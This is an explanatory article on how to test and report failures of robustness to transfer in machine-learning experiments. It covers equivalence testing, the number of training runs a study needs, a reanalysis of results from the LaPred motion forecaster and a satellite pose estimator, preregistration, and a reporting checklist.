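An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with a difference of exactly zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can occur because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. In one of their examples, the heart rates of two small groups don't differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data are still consistent with a difference of more than three beats per minute.

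This mistake is especially likely in machine learning studies because they often compare only two or three training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The models were scored on how well they distinguished familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores differed by only 0.0056, less than the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. Knopov and Shvai estimate that even if the two methods had been equally good, two runs of each would have had only about a 3% chance of establishing that they were equivalent.

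In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define a "negative result" in the usual way, as a failure to reject the hypothesis that a new method is no better than existing ones. This definition covers no transfer, negative transfer and an inconclusive test, but a developer should respond to each differently. They should drop the noise training as useless if there is no transfer, avoid it as harmful if transfer is negative, and run a larger test if the result is inconclusive.

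### Testing against a margin fixed in advance

Equivalence testing reverses the usual question. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to refute that. The standard procedure, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for researchers in psychology, uses two one-sided tests. With an estimated gain $\hat{g}$ and its standard error SE, they are

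$$\frac{\hat{g}+\delta}{\text{SE}} > t_{\text{crit}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\hat{g}-\delta}{\text{SE}} < -t_{\text{crit}}$$

The left-hand test rules out harm as large as the margin, and the right-hand test rules out a gain that large. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both means the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, and vice versa.

For example, suppose real tracks raise a forecaster's minFDE from 2.2 to 3.0 m. The team sets the margin at 10% of this gap, or 0.08 m. It then trains five pairs of forecasters, one in each pair with synthetic noise and the other without. Both forecasters in a pair use the same random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the training data. On real tracks, the gains from training with noise are 0.05, −0.02, 0.03, −0.04 and 0.03 m.

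The mean gain is 0.01 m, with a standard error of 0.017 m and a 90% interval of −0.03 to +0.05 m. The two test values, 5.3 and −4.1, are both well beyond the critical value of 2.13 in magnitude, so the result is no transfer. If the team had stopped after two pairs, the mean would have been 0.015 m and the interval −0.21 to +0.24 m, which is inconclusive. The difference would have been non-significant in an ordinary test in both cases.

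This interval covers only the variation between training runs. Knopov and Shvai show that when every run uses the same test set, the statistical test applies only to the difference on that test set. Estimating the uncertainty about other drives requires resampling the scenes, but resampling cannot show what would happen in another city or with another sensor.

The margin depends on the decision at stake. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest result that would change what people do. Adding noise to training tracks takes little work, so a developer might adopt it for a small gain, and a wide margin would be hard to defend. With a margin of half the gap, a method that repaired 40% of the damage could count as no transfer. Drug regulators by convention require the ratio between two drugs' average concentrations in the body to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Motion forecasting has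 no such convention, so each study has to justify its own margin.

A team that didn't fix a margin in advance can still report what its data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated from the data as bounds on the effect, not as proof of equivalence. It treats one result as inconclusive because the bound was as wide as 0.43 standard deviations. In the five-pair example, the team could report that its data rule out a gain above 0.05 m.

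### How many training runs?

Knopov and Shvai also derive how many runs a study needs. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero, each version needs roughly

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\,(1.64+1.28)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{17\,\tau^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the score between runs of one version. If minFDE varies by 0.1 m between runs and the margin is 0.08 m, this gives 27 runs, or 28 with their correction for small samples. Doubling the margin reduces the number to 8.

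These numbers assume that the two versions are exactly equal. In the image-model comparison, Knopov and Shvai calculated that 12 runs per method would be enough under this assumption. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, each method would need 42 runs.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed, as in the five-pair example, where the gains varied by only 0.04 m. But it didn't help in the image-model comparison, where runs of the two methods with the same seed were no more alike than runs with different seeds.

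A team also needs $\tau$ to use the formula, and two runs give almost no information about it. Based on the two runs per method in that comparison, the required number of runs could have been anything from 4 to several thousand. Knopov and Shvai recommend doing a pilot of four to six runs per method and leaving those runs out of the final test. Even with five runs, estimates of the variation are often too low. When Knopov and Shvai tried the procedure on a collection of 1,000 trained networks, studies planned for an 80% chance of success succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variation raised this to 78% to 80%.

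### What a study must establish first

Robustness can fail to transfer only if the forecasters gained some under synthetic noise. A report of failure must therefore show that gain, with its own uncertainty interval, for the same trained forecasters that were tested on real perception errors.

Real tracks must also have clearly increased the error of the forecaster trained without noise. This increase is the gap, and the share closed is the gain from training with noise divided by the gap, so a small gap makes the share meaningless. If real tracks add only 0.05 m to the error, a chance difference of 0.03 m between runs would appear to close 60% of the gap. In that case it is better to report only the difference in metres.

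Finally, a forecaster must be able to repair some of the harm, and it can't repair the loss from cars that the detector never found. Training another version of the forecaster on real tracks from separate drives helps check this. If this version improves and the noise-trained one doesn't, the noise was probably a poor imitation of the real errors. If neither improves, the loss may come from missing cars or the training procedure may be ineffective, so the study provides little evidence about the noise.

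### The LaPred results as a case

The experiment in which Xu and colleagues finetuned the forecaster LaPred is a good test of these rules. LaPred's minADE was 1.237 m with curated tracks and 2.142 m with tracks from the camera system UniAD. Training on shifted positions lowered the second figure by 0.166 m, so it closed

$$\frac{0.166}{2.142-1.237} \approx 18\%$$

of the gap. The table gives the same calculation for every tracker and three of the scores. A minus sign means that the gap widened.

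| Training and test tracks | mAPf | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted positions, tested on VoxelNext (lidar) | −1.6% | −43% | −10% |
| Shifted positions, tested on UniAD (camera) | 1.2% | 18% | 30% |
| Shifted positions, tested on MUTR3D (camera) | 1.6% | 5% | 27% |
| VoxelNext's own tracks | 5.0% | 33% | 50% |
| UniAD's own tracks | 3.1% | 59% | 72% |
| MUTR3D's own tracks | 1.8% | 21% | 42% |

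Hardly anything helped as measured by forecasting average precision. The distance scores were better: training on real tracks recovered a good part of the lost performance, and shifted positions helped on both camera systems. If a paper reported only one of these measures, its conclusion could depend on which one.

Most of the gap in average precision comes from missed vehicles, which makes the gains from training look tiny. If LaPred had forecast the 49% of objects that VoxelNext found as well as it did with curated tracks, its average precision would have been about 0.49 × 0.760, or 0.37. It scored 0.317, so better forecasting could have closed only about 0.055 of the total gap of 0.443. Training on VoxelNext's own tracks closed about 40% of this smaller gap, while training on shifted positions widened it by 13%. By the same calculation, training on UniAD's own tracks closed 32% and training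 on shifted positions closed 13%. For MUTR3D, the figures were 15% and 13%. These figures are rough, because they ignore false detections and treat all classes alike.

The distance scores have the opposite problem. The curated score averages over all the moving vehicles in the test, but the real score covers only those the tracker found, which are often the easier ones. If LaPred's minADE with curated tracks were 1.0 m on the vehicles VoxelNext found, instead of the 1.237 m for all of them, the gap would be 0.67 m instead of 0.43 m, and training on VoxelNext's tracks would close 21% of it instead of 33%. Scoring the curated tracks on the same vehicles would remove this uncertainty.

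The 43% in the table, for shifted positions on VoxelNext tracks, also needs checking. In that comparison minADE rose by 0.186 m and minFDE by only 0.056 m, while in the other five minFDE changed by 1.5 to 5.6 times as much as minADE. This is possible if the training mainly harmed the first few seconds of the forecasts, but it could also be a misprint. If minADE actually rose by 0.0186 m, the gap widened by 4%.

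Xu and colleagues report no seeds, repeated runs or intervals, so all three results for shifted positions are strictly inconclusive, although the estimates point to partial transfer for the camera systems and negative transfer for VoxelNext. If minFDE varied by 0.1 m between runs, as in the earlier examples, the 0.32 m improvement on UniAD tracks would probably be real, the 0.19 m improvement on MUTR3D tracks could be chance, and the 0.06 m worsening on VoxelNext tracks would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

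The experiment has no score on shifted positions after the training, so it also can't show there was a gain to carry over. It does show that real tracks worsened the baseline's forecasts, and the gains from training on real tracks suggest that a forecaster can recover some of the lost performance.

### A model statement

An accurate summary of the LaPred results might read:

> We finetuned LaPred on nuScenes with 30% of past positions shifted by up to 2 m, and tested it on tracks from three perception systems. For moving vehicles that the tracker found, minFDE changed by +0.06 m with VoxelNext (lidar), −0.32 m with UniAD (camera) and −0.19 m with MUTR3D (camera). Average precision over all moving vehicles, including those the tracker missed, changed by −0.007, +0.007 and +0.009 respectively. Each figure comes from one training run, so we cannot say for any of the trackers whether the gain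 is absent. We did not measure the gain on shifted positions. Shifting 10% or 50% of the positions gave worse results.

This is less striking than "noise training does not transfer", but a reader can tell which system each number belongs to and what is still unknown. With the invented five-pair study, a team could make a stronger claim:

> Training with independent Gaussian noise closed 80% of the gap under that noise. On tracks from one lidar system, it improved minFDE by 0.01 m (90% interval −0.03 to +0.05 m, five pairs of runs), inside the 0.08 m margin we fixed before the test. We therefore found no transfer for this forecaster, tracker and set of drives.

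Neither statement says anything about synthetic noise in general. A different noise model could still help on the same tracks.

### Results by seed and condition

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, November 2026) shows why averages are not enough. Dolgov trained networks on computer-generated images of a satellite to estimate its position and orientation. The benchmark, SPEED+, provides real test images of a model satellite lit either by diffuse light or by a harsh lamp that imitates the sun. Dolgov trained some networks with artificial changes to brightness, contrast, blur, noise and glare. The table gives the resulting change in orientation error in radians (0.1 rad is about 6°) for networks in which the last stage of the image model was trainable.

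| Seed | Diffuse light | Sun lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.183 | +0.116 |
| 43 | −0.185 | −0.265 |
| 44 | −0.170 | −0.047 |

The average change was −0.18 rad in diffuse light and −0.07 rad under the lamp. A 90% interval calculated from the differences for the three seeds is −0.19 to −0.17 rad for diffuse light and −0.39 to +0.26 rad for the lamp. The training clearly helped in diffuse light, but the lamp result is inconclusive because its interval includes zero.

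Dolgov also repeated one training run with the same seed on different hardware. The error under the lamp changed by 0.14 rad, more than the average effect of the artificial changes. Publishing the seed is therefore not enough for others to reproduce a result exactly.

Dolgov warns that a gap between synthetic and real results can shrink because the synthetic result gets worse. When Dolgov kept the whole image model fixed and trained only a small output network, the artificial changes lowered the error under the lamp by 0.07 to 0.13 rad but raised the error on unmodified synthetic images by 0.13 to 0.17 rad. More than half of the apparent narrowing came from this increase. A forecasting study can avoid the problem by always measuring the gap from the curated-track error of the forecaster trained without noise, and by also reporting the absolute errors.

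### Was the training just badly tuned?

When robustness fails to transfer, better settings might have worked. Nobody can rule this out completely, because there are always more noise levels, learning rates and training lengths to try. This is a strong objection to the LaPred experiment, which tested three proportions of shifted positions and one learning rate, and used noise that was not fitted to any tracker's errors.

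Dolgov tested the objection. For the version with a fixed image model, he tried six combinations of learning rate and training length and kept the one that did best on synthetic images. The error on synthetic images fell from 1.03 to 0.93 rad, but the error on real images barely changed, going from 1.76 to 1.75 rad in diffuse light and from 1.99 to 2.00 rad under the lamp. Poor tuning of those two settings therefore didn't explain the weak results on real images.

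However, also training the last stage of the image model made a large difference, lowering the error under the lamp to 1.53 rad. A claim that better synthetic results don't carry over would have been true only of the networks with a fixed image model.

The team can best answer the objection by stating which settings it searched and limiting its claim to that range. Both versions of the forecaster should get the same number of tuning attempts, on drives that aren't part of the test. The team can also train on real tracks with the same settings. If that works, the procedure can produce a gain, though the noise may still need different settings. Positive results deserve the same suspicion, since a badly tuned baseline can make noise training look useful.

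### Preregistration and publication

A team that decides after the test which margin, tracker or score matters can usually find one that suits its conclusion. Preregistration prevents this by putting the hypotheses and decision rules in a dated record before anyone sees the results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes two forms of it in machine learning. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop reviewed experimental plans before there were any results. With a lighter template from 2023, researchers fix the question, data, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set.

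Dolgov used a simple form of preregistration, committing rules to a public code repository before opening the results. Under one rule, he would keep a claim about blur and noise only if removing them lowered the error under the lamp for all three seeds. Removing them lowered the error for only two, so he downgraded the claim to a hypothesis. In total, he weakened or qualified earlier claims under five of his rules. The dates come from his own repository rather than an independent registry, and he recorded some of the rules only about two hours before opening the results. But he lists where he departed from the plan, so readers can judge how much the departures matter.

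Preregistration is still uncommon. Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to the speed of the field and the flexibility researchers want. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals don't require it, and researchers who have used it recommend it overall, despite reporting more stress and longer projects.

Cheating is also easy when experiments are quick to run. A team could replay 50 noise settings, pick the one with the desired result and then register a study of it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many variants they tried. Researchers could still lie, but sharing raw outputs would make it easier to catch them.

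Registered predictions can also be untestable. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks each of its predictions as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as passed or failed. If noise training brings no gain even under synthetic noise, a prediction about transfer is unscoreable.

When robots are tested in the real world, the test conditions need as much care as the statistics. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested one shirt-folding policy from the same starting positions before and after they reorganised their laboratory. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before and in none of 8 afterwards. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they could have mistaken its effect for a difference between the policies. They recommend alternating between policies in one session, not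 telling the evaluator which one is running, and writing down the success criteria beforehand.

A failure to transfer is worth publishing if it was carefully tested, because otherwise other teams will repeat the experiment. Karl and colleagues also warn that a field that publishes mainly successes will contain too many false ones. They list a few outlets for negative results, including the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!". *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models have made such results more useful, since finding a past failure now takes less effort than repeating it. Accurate labels therefore matter more, because an inconclusive test filed as a failure could discourage others from trying a method that works.

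### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports a failure to transfer should include:

- **Outcome:** one of the four outcomes for each tracker, with the margin, the reason for it and the date the team fixed it.
- **Absolute errors:** scores on curated, synthetically perturbed and real tracks, for the forecasters trained with and without noise.
- **Trackers:** separate results for each detector and tracker, with their software versions and the share of agents they missed.
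- **Agents:** distance scores for the same agents under every input, and average precision over all true agents.
- **Noise settings:** every type and level of noise the team tried, including those it dropped, and the drives it used to choose between them.
- **Runs:** the number of training runs, the seeds, the hardware and the result of each run.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals for the gains under synthetic noise and on real tracks, with a note on whether they cover training runs, scenes or both.
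- **Comparison training:** results for a forecaster trained on real tracks, and for one that received the same amount of extra training on clean tracks.
- **Failures:** crashed runs, agents without a forecast, and a description of the worst errors. Thomas and colleagues kept runs that they never carried out separate from runs that failed, which avoids blaming a system for a missing test.
- **Data:** the tracks, weights and per-agent results that a replay study should release, plus the analysis code. Dolgov released predictions for every image, along with a script that checks each number in the paper against them.
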